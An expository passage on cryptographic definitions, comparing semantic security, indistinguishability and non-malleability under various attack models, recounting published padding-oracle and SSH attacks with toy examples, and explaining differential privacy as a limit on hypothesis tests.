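Sloan's first repair was to consider only oblivious systems. A system that exposes the all-zero message must now do so under every distribution, including the one in which that message is half the traffic, so it fails all three definitions.

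He gives a theoretical reason and a practical one. The theoretical reason is that the three definitions are equivalent for oblivious systems, which he calls a desirable property. This looks circular, because the equivalence is supposed to be evidence that the definitions are right, and here it is also a reason for choosing them. If the authors had tried one setting after another until the definitions agreed, that agreement would be little evidence that they are right.

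The practical reason does not depend on the equivalence. Cryptographers normally try to design systems that are secure for all messages, whatever their probabilities. Goldwasser and Micali's own cipher already had this property, although they had considered only the weaker, aware kind of security. Another reason, which Sloan does not give, is that an aware system relies on an accurate description of the message probabilities. A user who describes all messages as equally likely and then sends the all-zero message has no protection, which is a version of Shannon's worry about where the enemy's prior probabilities come from. The repair also makes semantic security and Y-security more demanding instead of weakening indistinguishability. The circularity therefore seems fairly harmless here, although repairs made after the fact generally deserve suspicion.

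The second repair applies only to Yao's definition. Yao had assumed deterministic private-key encryption, and his Alice and Bob were Turing machines, which are ordinary algorithms with nothing built in. Sloan extended the definition to randomized public-key encryption and turned Alice and Bob into circuits. He worried that ciphertexts are long, random-looking strings, and two people who share a random string may be able to compress their messages better even if the string is unrelated to them. Every encryption system might then fail Yao's definition, however good it was. Circuits can have a random string built in, so Alice and Bob share one whether or not they have the ciphertexts, and any extra compression the ciphertexts allow must come from what they reveal about the messages.

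This reason does not depend on the other definitions, but the repair does help the proof. Once unrelated encryptions have replaced all the ciphertexts, the proof must show that Alice and Bob can do equally well without any list from outside. They can, because their circuits may contain such an encryption.

### Telephone calls and phone books

Sloan also distinguished two ways of using public-key encryption that earlier work had treated as one. In the three-pass setting, Alice tells Bob that she has a message, Bob generates a new key pair and sends her the public key, and she replies with the ciphertext. Alice therefore chooses her message before the key exists. In the one-pass setting, she looks up Bob's public key in a directory, so her message may depend on it.

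A three-pass definition can cover every message, but a one-pass definition can't, because one of the two candidate messages might be Bob's decryption key, and an adversary who knows the candidates could use it to decrypt. Sloan therefore limits one-pass security to messages that an efficient algorithm can find from the public key. For indistinguishability, he adds a second adversary, the message finder, which takes the public key as input and outputs two messages. For semantic security, the second adversary outputs a distribution, in the form of a program that generates messages.

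The three definitions are equivalent in this setting too. The earlier proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability still works, with the message finder supplying the two equally likely messages. The eavesdropper learns the two messages by sampling a few times from the program that generates them.

But one-pass security and three-pass security are different properties. Suppose Bob's public key includes a random 100-bit string s, and the encryption algorithm sends a message unencrypted if it equals s. This is harmless in the three-pass setting, because a message chosen in advance equals s with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In the one-pass setting, however, the message finder can read s in the public key and select it as the message. A system with this flaw can therefore satisfy all three definitions for telephone calls but none for phone books. Neither equivalence helps a designer decide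 which setting applies, because that depends on how people will use the keys.

### Seven definitions for encryption without coin tosses

The method spread to other kinds of encryption. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues wrote in *Deterministic Encryption* (2008) that equivalence proofs "increase our confidence" in having the right notion of privacy and supply definitions that are easy to use.

Deterministic encryption makes encrypted databases much faster to search. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, whereas randomized encryption requires going through every record. But deterministic encryption also lets an eavesdropper test guesses, so it can at best protect messages that are too unpredictable to guess. All seven definitions in the paper therefore assume that each possible message has only a negligible probability and that the choice of messages does not depend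 on the public key.

Six of the seven definitions are versions of semantic security. Depending on the version, the adversary tries to compute any information about the messages, a single yes-or-no fact, or a yes-or-no fact that is about as likely to be true as false. For each of these goals, the adversary's success can be compared with either that of a simulator that never sees the ciphertexts or its own success when given ciphertexts of unrelated messages. The seventh is a form of indistinguishability, in which the adversary has to tell which of two distributions the encrypted messages came from.

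Some implications are trivial, since a system that hides all information also hides yes-or-no facts. Bellare and colleagues prove five more, which together make the definitions equivalent. Indistinguishability implies security for evenly balanced yes-or-no facts, measured against unrelated ciphertexts. This implies security for all yes-or-no facts, then for arbitrary information, and then under the definition that uses a simulator. The weakest form of that definition implies indistinguishability.

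The step from yes-or-no facts to arbitrary information is short and comes from earlier work by Dodis and Smith. Suppose an adversary correctly names a 20-bit value with probability 30% when it has the real ciphertexts and 10% when it has unrelated ones. The adversary is then asked only whether the number of 1s in a random subset of the 20 positions is odd, and it answers using the value it named. It is always correct if that value is right, and correct half the time if the value is wrong. Its success rates become 65% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 but does not disappear.

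Bellare and colleagues then use this step to prove a cipher secure. Their proof must handle an attacker who receives ℓ bits of extra information about the message. Guessing those bits divides the attacker's success by 2^ℓ, which ruins the proof when ℓ is large. Since they need to consider only yes-or-no facts, ℓ is 1 and they lose a factor of 2.

The result is weaker evidence for a formalization than the one from the 1980s, because six of the definitions are variations on one idea and all seven rest on the same assumption about messages. Their agreement doesn't help someone who encrypts a yes-or-no answer, which deterministic encryption can't hide.

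### Symbols and bit strings

Abadi and Rogaway (2000), in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, tried to connect two communities with little in common. One treats encryption symbolically, without probabilities or running times. A ciphertext is an expression {M}K, and an adversary can recover M if it can obtain the key K and otherwise learns nothing. Two expressions are equivalent if they look the same once a blank box replaces every part the adversary can't decrypt. Thus {0}K and {1}K are equivalent, because each is a box, but the pairs (K, {0}K) and (K, {1}K) are not, because each pair includes the key that decrypts its ciphertext. The other community treats messages and keys as bit strings and asks whether an efficient adversary can tell two distributions of strings apart.

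Abadi and Rogaway proved that if two expressions are symbolically equivalent, no efficient adversary can distinguish the corresponding distributions of strings. The proof assumes that the encryption scheme hides both the length of a message and whether two ciphertexts use the same key, which the standard definitions do not require. They chose this stronger notion because it matches the symbolic account, and they showed how to achieve it with standard ciphers.

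The other condition is that no key may encrypt itself, directly or through a chain of other keys. The symbolic account treats {K}K as just another blank box. But a secure scheme can be modified to send the message unencrypted whenever the message is the key. An adversary who doesn't know the key has almost no chance of triggering this, so the modified scheme still meets the standard definition. Yet encrypting the key under itself even once reveals the key and everything encrypted under it. This is the same trick as with the all-zero message, and Goldwasser and Micali already knew of the problem with keys when they published their paper.

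Abadi and Rogaway note that the converse of their theorem fails for "a fairly trivial reason." A scheme may replace every message outside its permitted range with the same string, so that expressions with different symbolic meanings produce identical distributions. They did not explore whether the converse holds when the range is large enough. Their theorem allows a protocol designer to rely on a symbolic proof of secrecy, but a failed symbolic proof does not imply that a real attack exists.

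## Stronger attacks on encryption: where the equivalence holds and where it fails

The three definitions from the 1980s assume an eavesdropper who has the public key and some ciphertexts but does not interfere. Real attackers can also send ciphertexts to the receiver and observe the response. Goldwasser and Micali's cipher satisfies all three definitions if squares are hard to recognize, but an attacker who can interfere defeats it easily. In the example with N = 33 and y = 2, the number 4 is an encryption of 0. An attacker who intercepts it can multiply it by 2 to get 8, which is an encryption of 1. Multiplying by y always reverses the encrypted bit, so the attacker can change a yes to a no, or the reverse, without knowing which was sent. If the attacker can also find out how the receiver decrypts the 8, it can reverse that bit to recover the original.

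### Three grades of attack

*Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) forms each definition by combining a goal, such as indistinguishability, with an attack model. The attack models differ in whether and when the adversary may use a decryption oracle, an imaginary device that decrypts whatever ciphertext it receives.

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary can encrypt any messages it likes but has no decryption oracle. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, so all the earlier public-key definitions use this attack model. In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which Moni Naor and Moti Yung formalized, the adversary can use the oracle until it receives the challenge ciphertext, the one it has to attack. Cryptographers also call this a lunchtime attack, after the scenario of an adversary using the receiver's computer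 during lunch. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, due to Rackoff and Daniel Simon, the adversary can keep using the oracle afterwards, on anything except the challenge ciphertext. Without that exception no scheme could be secure, because the adversary could have the oracle decrypt the challenge.

The exception looks odd because an attacker who can get ciphertexts decrypted would surely start with the one it cares about. Bellare and colleagues concede that the model seems artificial if taken "too literally", but they point out that much the same situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a key for a conversation. They recommend the adaptive model mainly because schemes that meet it can be used dependably in larger protocols.

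### The equivalence holds under every grade

In 1998 nobody had yet defined semantic security for chosen-ciphertext attacks. Bellare and colleagues wrote that they expected, and hoped, that it would still be equivalent to indistinguishability. Other cryptographers relied on this equivalence when they proved that a new scheme satisfied indistinguishability under adaptive attack and then said it had the strongest known form of security.

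Watanabe, Shikata and Imai (2003) supplied the missing proof in *Equivalence between Semantic Security and Indistinguishability against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, and Goldreich found one independently. Watanabe and colleagues connect semantic security and indistinguishability through a third property, non-dividability. The adversary chooses a distribution of messages, receives the ciphertext of a message drawn from it, and names a set of messages. The scheme is non-dividable if the encrypted message is hardly more likely to be in that set than an unrelated message from the same distribution.

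This restates semantic security. Claiming that a contract's salary is above $100,000 means claiming that the contract belongs to the set of contracts with such salaries. An adversary who can name a good set can also distinguish two messages, using essentially the same method as Dodis and Ruhl's distinguisher in the basic proof.

The proof needs only a small addition to handle decryption queries. The distinguisher has its own decryption oracle, so it forwards each of the adversary's queries and passes back the answer. The simulator in the definition of semantic security has no oracle, but it generates its own key pair, so it can decrypt the queries itself. The proof does not depend on the number or timing of the queries.

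For this reason, we can't use the equivalence to decide which attack model is right. The two definitions would be equivalent even under a silly model in which the oracle decrypts only ciphertexts that end in 0, because the distinguisher would forward those queries too. The serious models also come in many more than three grades. According to *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Phan and Pointcheval, 2004), no number of queries after the challenge can replace even one query before it, and the reverse is also true. Each pair of limits, i queries before and j after, therefore gives a different level of security. Since the distinguisher makes exactly as many queries as the adversary it runs, semantic security and indistinguishability are equivalent at every level.

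### Ciphertexts that nobody can usefully alter

Reversing an encrypted bit does not reveal it, so an attack of this kind needs a definition with a different goal. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor proposed non-malleability: given a ciphertext, no efficient adversary can produce a different one whose message is related to the original in a meaningful way. In Bellare and colleagues' version, the adversary chooses a distribution of messages and receives an encryption of a message x drawn from it. It then outputs a relation R and a new ciphertext, which decrypts to some x′. (It may also output several ciphertexts.) Its advantage is the size of the difference

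Pr[R(x, x′) holds] − Pr[R(x̃, x′) holds],

where x̃ is an unrelated message from the same distribution. The second probability removes the credit for relations that would often hold anyway. If x is a random bit under Goldwasser and Micali's cipher and R means "is the opposite of", the adversary multiplies by y and R always holds for x. It holds for x̃ half the time, so the advantage is 1/2.

Two goals and three attack models give six definitions, and Bellare and colleagues determined how each relates to the others. The results for a fixed attack model are as follows.

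| Attack | Non-malleability implies indistinguishability | Indistinguishability implies non-malleability |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext | yes | no |
| Lunchtime | yes | no |
| Adaptive | yes | yes |

The entry in the middle column is "yes" because an adversary who can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains can encrypt a related message, namely the same message with every bit flipped.

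The "no" in the first two rows follows from a counterexample built on any scheme E that satisfies indistinguishability under a lunchtime attack. The new scheme uses E to encrypt each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped, so 0110 becomes E(0110) followed by E(1001). The receiver decrypts the first half and ignores the second. An adversary who swaps the halves gets a valid encryption of the flipped message without knowing the original, so the new scheme is malleable even under a chosen-plaintext attack. It still hides the message, because the step-by-step argument that Goldwasser and Micali used for their cipher also works for the two halves.

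The same scheme fails under an adaptive attack, because the adversary can submit the swapped ciphertext to the oracle and read off 1001. This suggests why the two goals coincide under adaptive attacks. An adversary who can produce a ciphertext related to the challenge can also have it decrypted, and so learn something about the challenge. In the proof, a distinguisher draws two messages, gets an encryption of one, runs the non-malleability adversary to produce ciphertexts and a relation, has the ciphertexts decrypted, and checks whether the relation holds for the first message. Its advantage is half that of the non-malleability adversary, the same loss as in Dodis and Ruhl.

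Definitions that assume different attack models cannot always be ranked by strength. Non-malleability under a chosen-plaintext attack does not imply indistinguishability under a lunchtime attack, and the converse also fails. Only the definitions that allow an adaptive attack imply all the others. Bellare and colleagues think this helps "bolster the view" that the adaptive version is the right one.

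This agreement is better evidence than the agreement of semantic security with indistinguishability, because the two goals began further apart. Goldwasser and Micali wanted to keep messages private, while Dolev, Dwork and Naor wanted to stop people tampering with them. But the agreement cannot show that the adaptive model is the right strength. If a scheme is secure against adaptive attacks, it stops being secure when every ciphertext gains a final bit that the receiver ignores. The adversary can flip that bit, submit the altered ciphertext to the oracle and read the message, since the oracle refuses only the challenge itself. The scheme is also malleable, because the adversary can produce a second ciphertext of the same message. The scheme therefore fails both definitions, though it is hard to see whom the extra bit would harm. Watanabe and colleagues note that semantic security and indistinguishability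 are also equivalent under a slightly relaxed model, generalized chosen-ciphertext attack.

### Breaking into some of the senders

So far, definitions that use a simulator have been equivalent to definitions based on whether the adversary can tell two cases apart. The equivalence can fail when the adversary learns secrets after seeing the ciphertexts.

Suppose that 1,000 people send encrypted yes-or-no votes. An attacker records all the ciphertexts, studies them, and then breaks into 500 of the senders' computers. Each computer reveals a vote and the coin tosses that went into encrypting it. This is a selective opening attack, and the question is whether the other 500 votes remain secret. (*Selective opening security for receivers* studies the version in which the attacker obtains decryption keys instead.)

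A simulation definition requires that a simulator that sees only the 500 opened votes can do as well as the attacker. Under an indistinguishability definition, the attacker receives either the real unopened votes or a fresh set drawn to be consistent with the opened ones, and must be unable to tell which.

The simulator must first show the attacker 1,000 ciphertexts without knowing any votes. When the attacker picks its 500 victims, the simulator is given their votes and must produce coin tosses that would encrypt those votes to the ciphertexts already shown. If each ciphertext can stand for only one vote, and the votes are random, the simulator must have guessed all 500 correctly, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Starting again with the right votes doesn't help against an attacker who chooses its victims by hashing the ciphertexts, because the new ciphertexts would lead it to choose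 different people.

Bellare, Dowsley and colleagues (2011), in *Standard Security Does Not Imply Security Against Selective-Opening*, gave the first examples of schemes that satisfy ordinary indistinguishability but are insecure under selective opening. Their proof assumes only that there are hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Hofheinz, Rao and Wichs, in *Standard Security Does Not Imply Indistinguishability Under Selective Opening*, showed that ordinary indistinguishability does not imply the indistinguishability definition of selective-opening security either. *On definitions of selective opening security* shows that the two selective-opening definitions are not equivalent, by presenting one scheme that satisfies only the simulation definition and another that satisfies only the indistinguishability definition.

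### Keys that reveal only part of a message

In functional encryption, an authority issues restricted keys, each of which reveals one function of the encrypted data. Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, imagine the police asking a cloud service to search the encrypted photographs it stores for a particular face. The service would receive a key that decrypts the images containing that face and reveals nothing about the others.

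An adversary with a restricted key can win the usual indistinguishability game by choosing two messages for which the key gives different results. Boneh and colleagues therefore allow only pairs of messages that give the same result under every key the adversary holds.

This makes the definition too weak for some functions. Let π be a one-way permutation, a function that gives every input a different output and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a system should reveal π(x) and nothing else about x, but an insecure implementation sends x itself. The implementation still passes the game, because the adversary needs two different messages with the same value of π to attack it, and there are none. It fails a simulation definition, because a simulator that sees only π(x) would have to invert π to find x.

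But the simulation definition is too strong even for a simple kind of functional encryption. In identity-based encryption, senders use the receiver's name as the public key, and the authority gives each user a decryption key for that name. Suppose these keys are 1,000 bits long, and someone encrypts 1,100 random bits to a user called 0. The adversary does the following:

1. Hash the public parameters together with the ciphertexts, and call the result w.
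2. Ask for the key of the user named w.
3. Ask for the key of user 0 and decrypt everything.

A simulator has to imitate all of this, but it receives the 1,100 bits only at step 3. By then it has fixed its fake ciphertexts, because the name w depends on them. It now needs a key that decrypts them to the right bits. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys for 2¹¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so a suitable key exists with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Therefore, no identity-based scheme can meet the definition in this setting.

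The simulator can avoid this problem if the proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function with random outputs, and lets the simulator choose those outputs. It can then send random strings as ciphertexts and choose the hash outputs later so that the strings decrypt to the right messages. Boneh and colleagues use this idealization for systems that hide the message but not the rule about who may read it. They show that any such system that satisfies the game definition can be converted into one that satisfies the simulation definition, by masking each message with a hash of an encrypted random string. This is weaker than a full equivalence, in which the same schemes would satisfy both definitions, because the conversion changes the scheme.

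In ordinary public-key encryption, the simulator can encrypt a dummy message because it never has to open the ciphertext. It can't rely on this in selective opening or functional encryption. The 1980s equivalence between the two notions of secrecy therefore depended on the task as well as on the notions themselves. Barbosa and Farshim, in *On the Semantic Security of Functional Encryption Schemes*, later found other shortcomings in Boneh and colleagues' definitions and proposed replacements.

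### One bit from an error message

Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that a server's error messages can reveal enough for a chosen-ciphertext attack, even if the server never returns a decrypted message. Many engineers had considered such attacks theoretical because no sensible server would decrypt messages for strangers.

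The standard, PKCS #1, specified how to pad a message before encrypting it with RSA. The padded block starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the data. Some servers returned an error message when a decrypted block did not have this format. An attacker could therefore send any ciphertext and learn one bit, namely whether the format was correct.

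RSA lets the attacker use that bit, because multiplying a ciphertext by an encryption of s multiplies the hidden message by s. With the earlier toy key, 26 is an encryption of 5 and 8 is an encryption of 2. Multiplying 26 by 8 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 10, which is an encryption of 10, the product of 5 and 2.

In a small version of the attack, the modulus is 10,001 and a number has the correct format if it lies between 200 and 299. The attacker has a ciphertext of a correctly formatted message m, but doesn't know that m is 250. It multiplies the message by 34, 35, 36 and so on, and sends each resulting ciphertext to the server. The server rejects them all until the attacker reaches 41. Since 41 × 250 = 10,250, the remainder is 249, which has the correct format. The attacker now knows that 41m − 10,001 lies between 200 and 299, which reduces the hundred candidates for m to 249,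 250 and 251.

With real keys, only about one in 360,000 random ciphertexts may have the correct format, but each success shrinks the range further. Bleichenbacher estimated that an attacker would need about 2²⁰ ciphertexts, or roughly a million, to decrypt a message under a 1024-bit key. His tests on 512-bit and 1024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran them against his own simulated server, but Hal Finney checked three real servers for SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, and found that two leaked the information needed for the attack.

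The 1980s model does not cover this attack, but the adaptive model does, because it gives the adversary full decryptions and the attack needs only single bits. Bellare and colleagues write that the padding fails even under a lunchtime attack, although Bleichenbacher's method multiplies the target ciphertext and so needs the oracle after the target is known. Either way, a definition that Rackoff and Simon had published seven years earlier rules out the attack, but the designers of the standard had not required that definition.

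The next version of PKCS #1 switched to OAEP, a padding method that had a proof of chosen-ciphertext security. In 2001 Manger described an attack on OAEP implementations that needs little more than log₂ n queries for a modulus n, or just over a thousand for a 1024-bit key. The attack uses differences in how decryption fails, such as the error message or the time before it appears. These differences do not exist in the formal definition, where the oracle returns the same symbol for every invalid ciphertext. The current web protocol, TLS 1.3, no longer uses RSA to send keys, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains.

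### The length field in SSH

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found that its encryption was insecure by theoretical standards, and proved in *Authenticated encryption in SSH* that several modified versions resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered text from SSH as it was used in practice. They also showed in their paper, *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, that one of the modified versions with a proof would be vulnerable.

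An SSH packet begins with a 32-bit number that gives the packet's length. The number is encrypted, so the server has to decrypt the first block before it knows how much data to wait for. Only when all the data has arrived can it check the authentication tag, which reveals tampering. An attacker can exploit this order of events:

1. Record a ciphertext block whose contents are of interest.
2. Send it to the server as the first block of a new packet. The server decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length.
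3. Send more data, one block at a time, until the server reports a bad tag.

The amount of data needed reveals the supposed length. In the encryption mode SSH normally used, the sender combines each block of text with the previous ciphertext block, bit by bit, before encrypting it. The attacker has seen the relevant ciphertext blocks, so it can undo this step and obtain 32 bits of the original text.

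The main implementation, OpenSSH, makes the attack harder by rejecting implausible lengths. It first checks that the length is at most 2¹⁸, so the top 14 bits must be zero. A random block passes this check with probability about 2⁻¹⁴. OpenSSH then checks that the packet contains a whole number of blocks, and it responds differently if this second check fails. An attacker can therefore tell when a block has passed the first check, and learns 14 bits of text. A random block passes both checks with probability about 2⁻¹⁸, and the attacker can then go on to recover all 32 bits.

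These probabilities are small, and each failure ends the connection, so repeating the attack makes sense only if the same text, such as a password, is sent on every new connection. Albrecht and colleagues observed several successful 14-bit recoveries against an unmodified server but no successful 32-bit recovery in the time they had. Still, a 1 in 262,144 chance of learning 32 bits is thousands of times higher than the chance of guessing them.

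The proof did not cover the attack for two reasons. Its model had a single error symbol, so an adversary could not tell one kind of failure from another, and it had no length field, so decryption always started with a complete ciphertext. Neither simplification is related to the choice between semantic security and indistinguishability. Albrecht and colleagues add that adopting an authentication method with a general proof of chosen-ciphertext security would not help if the length field remained encrypted. Three of the other proven versions resist the attack, although the old proof does not show why.

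In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) responded with a new model in which the amount of data the receiver waits for can depend on what it has decrypted. They used it to analyse SSH in counter mode, one of the resistant versions.

### The critics

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have collected such cases for years. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they report "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right, and argue that even elegant definitions overlook many kinds of attack. The journal published the paper despite very unfavourable reports from both referees. In their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they note that even the definition of indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack, long considered settled, existed in subtly different versions, as Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz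 pointed out in 2009.

In some of their cases, the mathematical description doesn't match the real system. When two Bluetooth devices connect, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and their owner compares a six-digit number on the two screens. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 security proof for this procedure assumed that the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol it depended only on the first. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both second coordinates with 0 without changing the number on the screens. Each device's key is then 0 if its secret random number is even, so with probability 25% both devices use a key that the attacker knows.

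Koblitz and Menezes think that a proof can rule out whole classes of attack, and that an obstacle to a proof can reveal a weakness in the design. But they warn that changing a design to make a proof work may introduce a vulnerability that the model does not cover. For example, engineers sometimes add dummy steps to a computation so that its running time does not reveal the key. An attacker who can cause hardware faults may then identify the dummy steps, because a fault in one of them does not affect the result.

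Extending a model after each attack, as Paterson and Watson did, accounts for that attack but gives no assurance about the next one. However, two of the critics' examples, the padding attack and the attack on OpenSSH, broke systems that did not meet existing definitions. The definition itself was inadequate only for the proven version of SSH, which nobody attacked in practice but which would be vulnerable if programmers added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An equivalence theorem would not have helped in any of these cases. Before 1998, engineers could have learned from one that indistinguishability was as good as semantic security against an eavesdropper, but they would still have had to notice that their servers were responding to strangers' ciphertexts.

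## Differential privacy as a limit on any observer's hypothesis test

Anyone may read a statistical agency's tables, including people who want to find out about a particular person, so the agency can't separate intended readers from everyone else as encryption does. Agencies used to rely on removing names and addresses. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) describe how Latanya Sweeney compared a medical database without names to public voter rolls in 1997. Using only sex, postcode and date of birth, she identified the governor of Massachusetts. She also found that these three facts are enough to identify 87% of the US population.

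Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006. It is a condition on the procedure that produces the published figures, not on the figures themselves. The procedure, called a mechanism, uses randomness, and the condition limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Some versions of the definition replace the record and others add or remove it. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D₀ and D₁ and every set S of possible outputs,

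Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset may play the part of D₀, so the limit applies in both directions.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the number is 632 with Alice's record and 631 without it. The hospital can add Laplace noise, a random number whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. Since the two counts are one apart, any published number is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, and δ is 0.

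A positive δ allows mechanisms that exceed the ratio e^ε only on outputs that almost never occur. The usual example is adding noise from the normal distribution, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails. But δ has to be very small, because a mechanism that publishes one person's complete record, chosen at random from n, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and reports that people usually choose a δ far below 1/n.

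According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), people often misinterpret δ as the probability that the ratio of an output's probabilities on two neighbouring datasets exceeds e^ε. Keeping that probability at or below δ is sufficient for differential privacy, but not necessary. Suppose a mechanism outputs 1 with probability 55% on one dataset and 45% on its neighbour, and otherwise outputs 0. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. Yet on the first dataset it outputs 1 with probability 55%, and the ratio for that output is 55/45, which exceeds e⁰ = 1.

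### The observer's test

Suppose an observer wants to know whether Alice's record is in the dataset. The observer knows every other record and exactly how the mechanism works, and has unlimited computing power. The output came from either D₀, which lacks Alice's record, or D₁, which contains it. Barber and Duchi (2014) use this kind of observer in *Privacy and Statistical Risk* and remark that definitions with weaker adversaries have often turned out to have fatal flaws.

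Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. The observer picks a set S of outputs, the rejection region, and answers "Alice is in the data" if the output falls in S. There are two ways to be wrong. The false-alarm rate a is the probability of giving this answer when Alice's record is absent, and the miss rate b is the probability of not giving it when her record is present:

a = Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] and b = Pr[M(D₁) ∉ S].

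An observer who ignores the output can make either rate small, but the two always add up to 1. A perfect test would have a = b = 0.

The theorem is that M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if, for all neighbouring datasets and every rejection region,

a + e^ε × b ≥ 1 − δ, and

e^ε × a + b ≥ 1 − δ.

Assume first that M is differentially private. The output falls outside S with probability 1 − a if the data are D₀ and with probability b if they are D₁. Applying the definition to the set of outputs outside S gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε × b + δ, which is the first inequality. Applying it to S, with the datasets swapped, gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε × a + δ, which is the second.

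For the converse, assume that both inequalities hold for every rejection region, and let T be any set of outputs. If the observer's rejection region is everything outside T, then 1 − a is the probability that M(D₀) lands in T, and b is the probability that M(D₁) does. The first inequality is then the condition in the definition. If the rejection region is T, the second inequality gives the same condition with the datasets swapped.

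An observer may also decide borderline cases by tossing coins. This amounts to choosing at random among several rejection regions, so the two error rates are averages over those regions, and the inequalities still hold. Running the output through other software first doesn't help the observer either, because a test on the processed output is also a test on the original output.

In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (2008, published in a statistics journal in 2010), Wasserman and Zhou proved one direction of this theorem for δ = 0. They showed that if a mechanism is differentially private, a test with false-alarm rate γ detects a person's record with probability at most e^ε × γ. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath stated the equivalence for every δ and proved both directions. They credit Wasserman and Zhou with the implication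 for δ = 0 and say that the same technique proves the rest.

### What such a short proof can show

The proof only restates the definition, taking the set of outputs as the rejection region. Even the equivalence of Shannon's two conditions for perfect secrecy requires Bayes' rule, whereas this theorem needs only the fact that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. Because the two definitions are nearly the same statement, their equivalence is hardly evidence that either is the right account of privacy.

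An exact equivalence with a limit on tests doesn't show that a definition protects people enough. Barber and Duchi's paper contains an example, although they use it for another purpose. They consider a definition weaker than differential privacy, under which the probability of any set of outputs may differ by at most α between neighbouring datasets. This is equivalent to requiring that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 − α, and the equivalence is as exact as the theorem for differential privacy. With α = 1/n and 10,000 people, no observer could get the sum below 0.9999, yet a mechanism that publishes one random person's full record meets the requirement. Barber and Duchi conclude that the definition doesn't protect people enough.

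The two statements have different origins in the sense that statisticians were studying false alarms and misses long before anyone defined differential privacy. But nobody seems to have started from the theory of testing and independently arrived at the requirement that a + e^ε × b be at least 1 − δ. The ε and δ in it come from the definition. Semantic security and ciphertext indistinguishability also came from the same two people, but proving them equivalent required building a distinguisher out of an adversary with a different task. No such construction is needed here, because the observer's test and the definition's output set are the same object.

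The translation into hypothesis tests is still useful because it explains ε and δ to people who know statistics. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) shows that some related privacy definitions have no direct translation of this kind. The translation also leads to tighter bounds on the privacy lost over repeated analyses. If an agency analyses the same data 100 times, each time with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. Allowing a total δ of one in a million reduces this to about 6.3 with the best earlier formula, and to about 5.8 with a formula that Kairouz and colleagues derived by thinking about tests. They also worked out exactly how much privacy such a series of analyses can lose in the worst case. Plotting the lowest possible miss rate against each false-alarm rate gives a mechanism's trade-off function,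 which can itself serve as a definition of privacy.

### Randomized response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys. In a common version, each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully; if it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4.

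Any one answer is deniable, but the answers together can still be used to estimate p, the share of the population whose true answer is "yes". The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 40% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the estimate for p is 30%, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

Either answer has probability 3/4 under one possible truth and 1/4 under the other, a ratio of 3. Randomized response therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

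Suppose an observer wants to find out whether Alice's true answer is "yes" and will tolerate false alarms only 5% of the time. By the second inequality, the miss rate is at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85, so the observer detects a true "yes" at most 15% of the time. The observer can reach this limit by accusing Alice only when she says "yes", and then only with probability 1/5. If her true answer is "no", this happens with probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 5%, and if it is "yes", with probability 3/4 × 1/5 = 15%. Accusing her every time she says "yes" gives 25% false alarms and 75% detections. Above 25% false alarms, the first inequality sets the stricter limit, and allowing 40% false alarms raises the best possible detection rate only to 80%.

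The protection weakens if the interviewer asks again and Alice tosses new coins. Two "yes" answers have probability 9/16 if the truth is "yes" and 1/16 if it is "no", a ratio of 9. An observer who tolerates 5% false alarms can then detect a true "yes" 45% of the time. The two values of ε add, since ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9.

### Auditors run the theorem backwards

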